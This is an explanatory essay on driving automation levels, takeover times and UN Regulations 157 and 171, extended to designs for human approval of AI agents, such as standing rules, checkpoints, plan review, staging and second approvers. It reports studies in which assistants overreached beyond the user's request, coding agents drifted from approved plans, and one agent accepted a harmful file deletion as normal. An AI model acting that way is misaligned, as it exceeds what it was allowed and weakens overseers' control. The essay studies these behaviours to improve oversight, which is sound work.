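Holding a phone delays drivers much more than just looking at a screen, probably because they have to put the phone down first. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

A slow takeover isn't always bad, because drivers take longer when they are given more time. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown. Speed doesn't show much understanding either. In one study, drivers responded in 0.87 seconds on average, but they only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

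Real drivers may well be slower than these figures suggest. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, and many took over more than once in a short time. Since the second takeover is about a second faster than the first, a driver who hasn't been asked to take over for months could be out of practice.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could be much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from these outliers. The meta-analysis supports their concern, because individual times varied more where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation.

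### Taking over well

After putting a foot on the brake, a driver taking back control still has to understand the traffic and steer steadily. Martens and Zhang stress that their meta-analysis didn't measure how well people did this.

Other studies suggest it takes much longer. In a 2014 simulator experiment, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. For much of that time the drivers were not yet driving as well as they normally would, though unsteady steering doesn't necessarily cause a crash.

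Zhang and colleagues describe a review by Radlmayr and Bengler of eleven studies, in which drivers given more time to take over did so more slowly but better. The reviewers considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. A carmaker that judged its warnings only by how fast people grabbed the wheel could therefore end up with faster but worse takeovers.

### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

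UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems sold as Level 3, which keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start at once if there is a severe failure.

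Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. Walch and colleagues, who reviewed 17 studies, thought 10 seconds seemed adequate but that the driver's condition and the situation would make a difference. It should be enough for most alert drivers to put down a phone and take the wheel. But it is far less than the 35 to 40 seconds Merat's drivers needed to steer steadily, and some people will take longer than 10 seconds to respond at all.

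In those 10 seconds, the car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 333 metres at 120 km/h, according to Inagaki's 2018 lecture. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment that took effect in 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

Under the regulation, the car must check that the driver is still available by confirming that they are in the seat with the belt fastened and looking for signs of wakefulness, such as blinking or head movements. These checks should detect a sleeping driver before an emergency occurs, although a driver can be awake but absorbed in a film.

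### What if the user doesn't respond?

J3016 gives a less complete answer than the UN regulation. Under its definition, a Level 3 system disengages "an appropriate time after issuing a request to intervene", and the user is supposed to be driving by then. This is the design that Inagaki rejects because it can leave nobody in control. Inagaki and Sheridan's critique, which Inagaki's lecture presents, compares the expected value of different kinds of request. In simplified form it needs four quantities:

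- *p* is the chance that the driver doesn't respond.
- *a* is the benefit if the driver takes over.
- *b* is the benefit if the automation handles the situation itself.
- *c* is the cost if nobody controls the car.

If the system switches off at the deadline, the expected value is (1 − *p*)·*a* − *p*·*c*. If it keeps control until the driver has taken over, the expected value is (1 − *p*)·*a* + *p*·*b*. The second design is better by *p*·(*b* + *c*), which grows with *p*, the chance that the driver doesn't respond.

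They also consider a request that the driver can refuse. If the driver refuses, the automation stays in control, but it still switches off if the driver does nothing, so this design ranks second. The worst of the four designs switches the automation off almost immediately after the request.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that Level 3 is not a sensible goal as defined. Their preferred design doesn't fit Level 4 either, because the system still prompts the driver to take over and acts as the fallback only if the driver doesn't. The 2014 edition of J3016 had a level for this design, called "High Automation", but the 2016 edition changed the definition. Inagaki and Sheridan would either restore the 2014 level or widen Level 3 to include the design.

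The calculation assumes that the automation can do something useful after the deadline. Often it can, for instance by stopping in its lane when a traffic jam clears. But if a failed sensor prompted the request, the car may be unable to stop much more safely than it would with nobody in control, so the second design has less of an advantage. Even then, the first design, which switches the automation off, would be better only if the automation did more harm than an uncontrolled car.

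Their second result concerns a car that also brakes gently when it asks the driver to take over. Braking gives the driver more time and makes a response more likely. With the preferred design, this helps if the driver would handle the emergency better than the automation, but it can make the outcome worse if the automation would do better, because more drivers take over.

The critique concerned the 2016 edition. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes in the current edition. This edition describes a "failure mitigation strategy", in which a car stops in its lane if a Level 3 user never responds, but it treats the stop as an optional vehicle function that is not part of the levels. UN Regulation 157 requires a similar response, so a Level 3 car approved under it is already close to the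 design Inagaki and Sheridan wanted.

### Is the scale itself to blame?

*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers in human-automation interaction, goes further and blames the whole scale for fatal crashes. It mainly criticizes Level 2, where it describes the driver's role as "leftover allocation", meaning that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, whether or not the remaining tasks make a workable job.

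The Level 2 driver has to monitor a system that usually works, which people do badly over long periods. The driver must also decide when to use the system, although they may not know its limits, and take over immediately if it fails. The article compares this to working with a colleague who has all the instructions and may hand you the unfinished work without notice, with you taking the blame if it then fails.

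One of its cases is Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in California in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier. Tesla denied responsibility, arguing that the crash could have happened only if he wasn't paying attention. The article argues that decades of research had made such inattention foreseeable, and a designer can be liable for failing to take precautions against a foreseeable accident. Uber responded to the Tempe crash by installing equipment that detects inattentive drivers, which may help, but people still find the job hard.

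The criticism of Level 2 driving is well founded, since the vigilance and complacency experiments and the Tempe crash all support it. It is harder to show that the J3016 scale caused the problems. Carmakers could have sold cars that steer and control their own speed even if the scale had no level for that combination, and J3016 does not prevent them from monitoring the driver or giving better warnings.

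SAE defends J3016 as a vocabulary, not a guide to design. An engineer can use the term "Level 2" to tell a colleague who is meant to watch the road, without claiming that the person will do it well. Kim and colleagues note that the standard is intended for experts, who need a common language, and that some of the trouble comes from the media and the public using it too. They also found that a clearly better scheme would be hard to produce. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute uses three simpler categories (assisted, automated and autonomous), but a study that looked for better names for Levels 2, 3 and 4 found none that worked best.

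Even specialists confuse the terms. Kim and colleagues list "lane keeping assistance" as a Level 1 feature, but in J3016 that name refers to systems that intervene only briefly and so don't count as driving automation.

The defence is weaker when people use the levels for more than conversation. SAE International says the purposes of J3016 include helping to settle the scope of laws and providing a framework for technical requirements. Under the standard, the system's design and the maker's instructions to the user determine the driver's role. A carmaker can therefore make constant supervision the driver's job partly by writing it in the owner's manual, and J3016 doesn't require evidence that ordinary drivers can do it.

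## Which parts of the driving levels carry over to AI agents?

J3016's levels divide the work of driving between a person and a car, while approval tiers sort an agent's actions by who must approve them first. Some designers have borrowed the driving levels for AI systems anyway, as in the AAM/5C model. Several of J3016's ideas are useful for agents, but nothing in it helps with approval itself.

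### What transfers

The most useful idea is probably the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a feature may drive. A company could write one for the payments agent that lets it pay suppliers already on file, in dollars, up to $1,000, on working days. Everything else would go to the finance manager.

Such limits help only if software can tell when the agent crosses them. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in cars, requires a carmaker to list the limits its system can detect and to justify to the authorities why any limit it can't detect doesn't make the system unsafe. Software can easily check whether a payment is within a $1,000 limit, but it can't easily check whether an invoice is genuine, because a forgery can fool the agent. Under a similar rule for agents, a company that relied on invoices being genuine would have to explain what else protects its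 money.

J3016 also requires designers to specify the fallback, meaning who or what takes over when the system fails. Suppose the connection to the bank drops at 2 am, after the agent has sent 120 of 200 payments. Before the run restarts, someone has to find out which payments went through, or some suppliers may get paid twice. If the company hasn't given that job to an on-call engineer or a separate program, the agent may restart the run without checking.

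The "minimal risk condition" is the driving version of a safe holding state, which for the payments agent could be a queue of unsent payments. But stopping isn't always safe, even for a car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped sideways in the road partway through a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. A police officer had to climb in and drive it away. The ambulance took another route, and police said the incident had no serious consequences.

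Finally, J3016 rates the feature in use rather than the whole car. A company could likewise rate the agent's invoice reading separately from its control over supplier records.

### What doesn't transfer

The driving levels divide continuous control between the person and the car, and no level has the car propose an action and wait for approval. At Level 3, a "request to intervene" means the person should take over the driving, not approve the car's next move. No driving level therefore describes what happens when the payments agent asks to change a supplier's bank account and makes the change once the manager agrees. SAE International also excludes systems that intervene only momentarily, but many of an agent's most serious actions, such as a transfer or a deletion, are just as brief.

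The driving levels do not rank actions by severity or reversibility. A Level 4 taxi stays at Level 4 whether it is slowly parking or crossing a busy junction. An agent rated the same way would have the same level for correcting an address as for changing a bank account.

J3016 can define Level 5 as driving wherever a typical driver could because most people know roughly what driving involves. An equivalent definition for agents, "anything a typical employee could do", would mean very little because employees do such different kinds of work. The same agent might pay invoices and write a script to merge duplicate customer records. A licensed driver can in principle take over from any driving feature in the car, but a finance manager supervising the agent may have no idea whether the script is safe.

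The levels that depend on a person also assume that the person is present. A Level 3 user is at least sitting in the car, but the payments agent may send its request at 3 am, when the manager is asleep.

### A driving rule with an approval step

UN Regulation 171 comes closer to approval tiers than J3016 does. It covers systems that steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. The version described here has applied since 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025), and its text appears in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). It distinguishes manoeuvres, such as lane changes, by how they begin:

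| Manoeuvre | What must happen first | If the driver does nothing | Closest approval tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver orders it without a prompt from the system | The car stays in its lane | None, since the person makes the decision |
| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes it and the driver agrees | The car stays in its lane | 4 (one approval) |
| System-initiated | The system announces it early enough for the driver to refuse | The car changes lane | 3 (veto window) |

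The regulation treats all of these systems as SAE Level 2, so a driving level doesn't show whether a car waits for the driver's consent or goes ahead unless the driver objects.

Several rules for driver-confirmed manoeuvres would suit an approval gate. The system may propose a manoeuvre only for a good reason, and it must give the driver enough time to confirm. It may not propose crossing a lane marking that cars aren't allowed to cross. Even after the driver agrees, the system should proceed only if the lane is clear, the reason still exists and the driver has looked in the appropriate direction. A payments agent could likewise recheck an approved payment just before sending it.

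If a driver refuses a system-initiated manoeuvre, the system may not start the same one again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. Without a similar rule, an agent could repeat a request until a tired manager gave in.

The regulation has moved steadily from having the car ask the driver before a manoeuvre towards having it announce the manoeuvre. The original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), left the rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. The 2025 version allows these manoeuvres only on motorways, and only while the car requires hands on the wheel. In June 2026 a UN committee adopted further amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. These let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and hands on the wheel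 everywhere else, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Countries get six months to object before amendments bind them, so the 2025 version still applied in early December 2026.

Evidence of safety doesn't seem to have driven these changes. When delegates discussed the latest amendments in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the drafting group didn't answer the question, replying instead that each round added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Norway also worried that the new version would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

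The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The regulation acknowledges in its introduction that driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether someone is mentally engaged. It also accepts that cars may not follow every country's traffic rules perfectly, and says the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". Green's criticism of human oversight policies applies here too, because the regulation relies on drivers to make up for the system's faults without showing that they can.

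The parallel with agents has limits. A driver can usually abandon a lane change halfway by steering back, but nobody can abandon a bank transfer halfway.

### The school bus in Austin

A Level 4 taxi has no human driver, but the companies that run these taxis employ remote workers to help when the car encounters a situation it can't handle. J3016 calls this remote assistance. The worker normally gives information or advice, and the car still does the driving. These workers resemble the person who approves an agent's actions more than a driver does, because they are far away and have to answer a question about a situation they weren't following.

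NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in which the answer was wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms (the signs that swing out from the driver's side) extended. The weather was clear, and the road was dry and had no central divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

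Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus. The stationary Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus when Texas law required them to stop, but none crashed.

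### Delays, staffing and bad advice

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies that operate automated vehicles to ask about their remote workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the answers, says that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

The companies that gave averages reported one-way signal delays of about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Waymo's figure was 0.15 seconds for workers in the United States and 0.25 for those overseas. May Mobility's worst case was half a second. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make it dangerous to drive a car remotely, but it found no research or federal standard on how much delay makes remote advice dangerous.

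These delays are probably a small part of the problem. A person needs seconds to notice a question, understand the scene and decide, and the report doesn't give figures for that time. Staffing could matter more. Axios reports that Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. If every car asked one question an hour, each worker would get one about every 84 seconds. Without knowing how often cars actually ask, outsiders can't tell whether the workers are rushed or mostly waiting.

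Half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines. Its overseas workers must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office asks whether a missing US licence or a slow connection contributed to the Austin error. Neither looks like a strong explanation. The worker was in Michigan, and the bus was standing still with its lights on and stop arms out throughout the exchange, so even a half-second delay shouldn't have hidden them.

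All seven companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system can "reject" suggestions from remote workers. But a car asks for help because it is unsure, so it often lacks the information to recognise a wrong answer. That may be why the Austin car didn't reject the one it was given. An agent that asks its manager whether a new bank account is genuine is in the same position. It could refuse an answer that contradicts something it knows, such as a fraud warning from the bank, but otherwise it would have to take the manager's word.

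There are still few rules for remote assistance. The first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles were adopted in June 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). But the UN working group behind the regulations lists remote assistance among the subjects they don't cover, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

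### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The Waymo asked a worker a factual question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?", without mentioning that it would drive past the bus if the answer was no. A worker who saw the question "May I pass this bus?" might have looked harder. The car also proceeded on a "no", which would normally stop the action at an approval gate. An AI agent that asks "Is this supplier's account already verified?" and pays if the answer is yes has the same weakness, because the manager may think they are only helping to fill in a record.

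A one-word answer also doesn't show how sure the worker was. "No" could mean that the lights were off, that the picture was unclear or that the vehicle didn't look like a school bus. The car had already stopped, which was a good holding state, and waiting for the bus to leave would have done little harm. With a third option such as "can't tell", the car could have stayed where it was.

These lessons from the design of the question are plausible, but it isn't established that the design caused the error. The preliminary findings don't cover what the worker could see, how long they took or why they answered "No". The NTSB is still investigating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

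One case also isn't enough to calculate an error rate. If remote workers answer thousands of such questions correctly for each mistake, asking them may prevent many more violations than it causes. Nobody outside the companies can check this while the companies withhold the number of requests.

The car might not have stayed put even without the worker's answer. Austin's school district had counted about two dozen cases of Waymo cars failing to stop properly for school buses by January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo had blamed a software fault that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Five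 other vehicles passed the same bus in the Austin case, but that isn't enough to settle the claim.

### Is the familiar scale worth borrowing anyway?

The best argument for using the driving levels is that people already know them. A number from 0 to 5 fits in a contract or on a product page, and regulators can refer to it, as Regulation 171 does. It can also be clearer than a product's name. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Under either name the driver has to supervise constantly, which an informed buyer can tell from "Level 2". Buyers of AI agents could use an equally short label that shows whether someone is supposed to be supervising.

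But familiarity helps only if the levels mean the same thing for agents, and Level 4 already means something different. A Level 4 car never depends on a person to take over, while an L4 agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* relies on its user to approve consequential actions. A manager who knows the driving levels could assume that a Level 4 agent needs nobody and leave its requests unanswered. An unfamiliar label would at least make the manager ask what it meant.

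Redefining the agent levels to match the driving ones would remove that confusion, but a single number still couldn't set the approval rule for each action. A company would do better to use J3016's questions without its numbers and add the approval rule that J3016 lacks. The entry for supplier payments might read: "The agent pays suppliers on file up to $1,000 on working days. Larger payments need the finance manager's approval, and new bank accounts need approval from two people. If the bank connection fails, unsent payments stay in the queue, and the engineer on call checks which payments went through."

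## Which designs make human approval work better?

A written rule for supplier payments sets when the agent must ask for approval, but it doesn't help the finance manager decide well. Designers have tried letting people set rules in advance, moving checks to better moments and showing approvers more useful information. They have also suggested changing who does the approving and for how long. Some of these ideas have worked in trials, but one sensible-sounding idea made people approve more actions they should have refused.

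### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

In August 2026 Yan had 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each participant used one of three designs:

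- **Per-action approval:** the person allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, the person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

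| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the 14.5-point gap could be due to chance, as could the 13 seconds that standing rules saved over per-action approval. In the other two groups, 94% and 97% of the requested actions still went through, so people weren't simply refusing everything.

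Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. The standing-rules group faced 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 became requests, and people approved 133 of them (67%). In the per-action group, people approved only 40% of the same kinds of request. If the standing-rules group had approved requests at that rate, about 61% of the overreach would have been blocked, much the same as with per-action approval.

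It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved so much more. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so those who saw requests may have been more permissive to begin with, but that can't explain most of the gap. For spending, 31 of 35 participants chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four had all refused it, approval would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the per-action group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

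Participants also went against their own stated wishes. Before the simulated day, they said how they would want the assistant to handle examples of these actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" for an action later got a request to approve it. They approved 24 of those requests.

The overreach was mild, no real money was at stake and the session took about 11 minutes. The four categories were also broad, so someone who wants duplicate files deleted but old records kept has little choice except "ask". But a "never" rule for reading private information would have blocked nothing useful, because every such action in the simulation was overreach. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, though they couldn't have known in advance that all of those actions would be overreach.

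Results from the automated-review group suggest that a shorter queue may not make people more alert. Seven of the group's ten requests were overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the per-action group, yet people approved about as many overreaching requests in both groups. The model had flagged every case of overreach, and people then approved 46% of them. Blocking all ten actions would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three actions the user wanted.

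Yan suggests that products could show users how many requests an "ask" rule is likely to produce, and turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient. The experiment tested neither idea. For the finance manager, an "ask" rule on bank details protects the company only as well as the manager checks each request. With the rule "never accept bank details from an invoice", the manager makes the decision in advance.

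### Where to put the checks

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as shopping and booking travel, and repeatedly saw the same sequence. The user *confirms* whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, the user *diagnoses* the problem by reviewing the steps from the beginning, and *corrects* the first wrong one. The agent then *redoes* the work from that point. With a single check at the end, an early mistake means a long search and much repeated work. Checking every step avoids this but wastes time on steps that were fine.

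Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time. If every step takes equally long, it comes to:

T(*i*, *j*) = *c* + P(no error)·V(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*)·[(*m* − *i*)·*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)·*r* + V(*m* − 1)]

- T(*i*, *j*) is the expected remaining time if the user has verified everything up to step *i* and next checks after step *j*.
- The sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.
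- *c* is the time to confirm a result, *d* to inspect one step, *f* to explain a correction and *r* to redo one step.
- V(*k*) is the shortest expected time from step *k* onwards, and is zero after the final check.

A program works backwards from the last step and picks the best next checkpoint for each starting point.

The table assumes a two-step task in which confirming takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds and redoing one takes a minute. It leaves out the agent's first run and the time to explain corrections, neither of which affects where the checks should go.

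| Chance that each step is right | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 98% | 13 seconds | 9 seconds |

Better agents need fewer checks. For a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues calculate that a user should check nearly every step if each is at most 70% likely to be right, but only the final result if each is 99% likely to be right. They were considering agents that completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. Current agents do much better, so their method would now result in fewer checks than it did in the study.

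In their trial, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. The saving was about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the checkpoints made the task 4.5% longer.

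The number of checkpoints may matter more than their exact placement. In simulations, randomly placed checkpoints performed nearly as well as the model's schedule, as long as there were about the right number of them.

The trial measured efficiency and can't show whether checkpoints prevent serious harm. The agent could redo everything it got wrong, and the formula counts a mistake only as lost time. If an agent sends money to a thief at step 3 and the user checks after step 5, the user may find the error and still not get the money back. The model also assumes that users always notice when a result is wrong, which Anthropic's experiment gives good reason to doubt. Zhou and colleagues' schedule would suit a draft report or a batch of address corrections, but not a series of bank transfers. They suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions as future work.

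### Approving a plan instead of each step

Many coding agents can show a plan and wait for the user to accept it before changing anything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plan review may therefore be a much better use of people's attention, since a plan arrives once and explains what the agent is trying to do.

But the two rates measure different things. Rejecting a plan is often a way to ask for a revision, and it wastes little effort because the agent hasn't started the work. A permission request usually concerns a small step towards something the user already wants. Neither rate shows what share of harmful plans or requests people stopped. The rejection rate for plans also varies between products. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites another coding system whose engineers approved 82% of its plans.

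Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten software practitioners, and six of them described skimming plans or rushing through them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. That is sensible when bad code can be thrown away, but someone who approves an agent's payments to suppliers can't review them afterwards and discard the bad ones. Another practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction. The restriction was documented only on another team's wiki, so no one could have found the problem by reading the plan alone.

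The tool Waypoint sets out a plan's assumptions and lets developers challenge each one. In a trial, 16 developers felt more in control with it than with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. They also raised more points about what the software should do and how to verify it, but they took longer. The trial didn't test whether they would stop a harmful plan.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) report a larger experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, including a credit card payment, and varied participants' involvement in planning and execution. Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors, but in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Taking part also didn't make their trust in the results more accurate, and a plausible plan could persuade them to trust an agent that was wrong.

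Even a good plan may not describe what the agent actually does. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by programming agents. A standard plan helped agents solve more problems, and repeating it during the run reduced violations of the plan, but a poor plan was worse than none. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found some "behavioral drift" in 86% of runs on one coding benchmark and 78% on another. These figures overstate how often a current agent would depart from a plan, because drift includes other problems and the tests used older models.

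Some departures from the plan are useful, because an agent may discover that its first idea won't work. But they are risky if the approver doesn't hear about them, which is more likely when the approver checks the plan instead of reviewing the code in full, as several developers did in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

Software can close some of this gap by enforcing the plan. Suppose the payments agent proposes to pay 200 invoices. The finance manager approves a list of payees, account numbers and amounts, and the software lets through only those payments. To use a different account, the agent has to ask again. Terminal 3's payroll credential works similarly. This approach suits work that someone can list in advance. It would be hard to apply to an agent investigating a network fault, since each step depends on the result of the last one.

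### Showing effects and keeping them reversible

Hossain and colleagues found that approvers do better when a request shows what an action would do. But if a command runs unfamiliar code, the software may not be able to predict the effect before the command runs.

Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the command run before the user reviews it. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's files. It keeps every change separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards it, which they call staging. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can undo the changes itself. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS blocks access to sensitive files until the user agrees.

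YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in 10 of them, but with YoloFS the real files were safe in all 11. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour and left the changes for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 approval requests per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about equally often.

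No people took part in these tests, so the results don't show whether a user would have rejected the changes in the remaining three tasks. In one of them, a script had deleted the project's source folder, and the agent considered this part of a normal deployment. A user who trusted that explanation might accept the deletion too. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out more than it would among hundreds of changed files.

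Staging helps even an inattentive approver, because it leaves time to notice a mistake before it becomes permanent. Among the reported incidents whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover. Other kinds of action can be delayed too. For example, an approved email to 40,000 customers could sit in an outbox for an hour before it goes out.

Clear displays can also reassure people too much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks in their improved display helped make people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, because the software sometimes ticked a requirement the agent had not met.

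### Reasons, planted tests and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support people who oversee agents. They draw on research in other fields, but they have not tested most of these proposals with agents.

Some proposals make the approver think before answering. The approver might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Some evidence for this comes from ordinary AI advice. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, an AI helped people choose healthier ingredients for meals. People followed its wrong suggestions less often when they had to decide first or wait for the advice than when the advice came with a simple explanation. They also liked these designs less, which could matter a great deal in a product that lets users turn approvals off.

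If a manager has to give a reason for each approval, a tired one can easily paste "checked, looks fine" sixty times a day. The form could instead require something the manager can get only by doing the check, such as the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the new account by phone.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors among the agent's requests. An approver who misses one might get a break or more training. The software must prevent planted actions from running.

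Research on visual search gives some support to this idea. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again. The practice worked by making people more willing to report a target, so similar practice might also lead approvers to stop more harmless actions. Feedback also helped the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

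Planted tests are less useful for grading individuals, because each person sees so few of them. If a manager catches 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. People may also learn to recognise the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for performance reviews. An approver who fears a bad score has a reason to refuse anything doubtful, even if that causes more false stops.

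Rotating approvers and enforcing breaks are also only proposals, but Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break restored people's vigilance makes them plausible. One drawback of rotation is that the new approver knows less about what the agent has been doing. A company could reduce this problem by changing approvers between tasks instead of in the middle of one.

### Independent approvers and second checkers

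Mitchell and colleagues would have someone who doesn't benefit from an action approve it, instead of the user who wants the task finished. For agents this is another proposal, but a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it could make a real difference. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The reform changed several things at once, so the rechecks may explain part of the improvement.

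However, an independent approver may know less about the work. A developer's colleague has no stake in a database change but might not realise which table matters. Independent approval is easier for payments, where someone outside the purchasing team can phone a supplier as well as someone inside it.

A second approver helps less than expected if each person leaves the hard work to the other. Psychologists call this social loafing. In a 2023 experiment by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, people searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Those who believed a robot had already inspected the boards found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time on the task and looked at about as much of each board, so logging how long an approver spends on each request might not reveal the problem.

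Results for pairs of people are not much more encouraging than those for a person checking a machine's work. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation failed to report and to follow a wrong automated instruction. This doesn't prove that either person tried less hard, since both could have trusted the same faulty display.

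Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, the second nurse nearly always knew the first one's answer beforehand. Doses checked this way had about as many errors as doses that only one nurse had checked. Truly independent checks were so rare that the study provides little evidence of how well they work.

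Two approvers could check a change to a supplier's bank account in different ways. One would phone the supplier on a number from the original contract. The other would compare the request with the supplier's past invoices and ask why the account is changing now. The software would hide each approver's answer from the other until both have decided.

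## Can an automated reviewer take over part of the approving?

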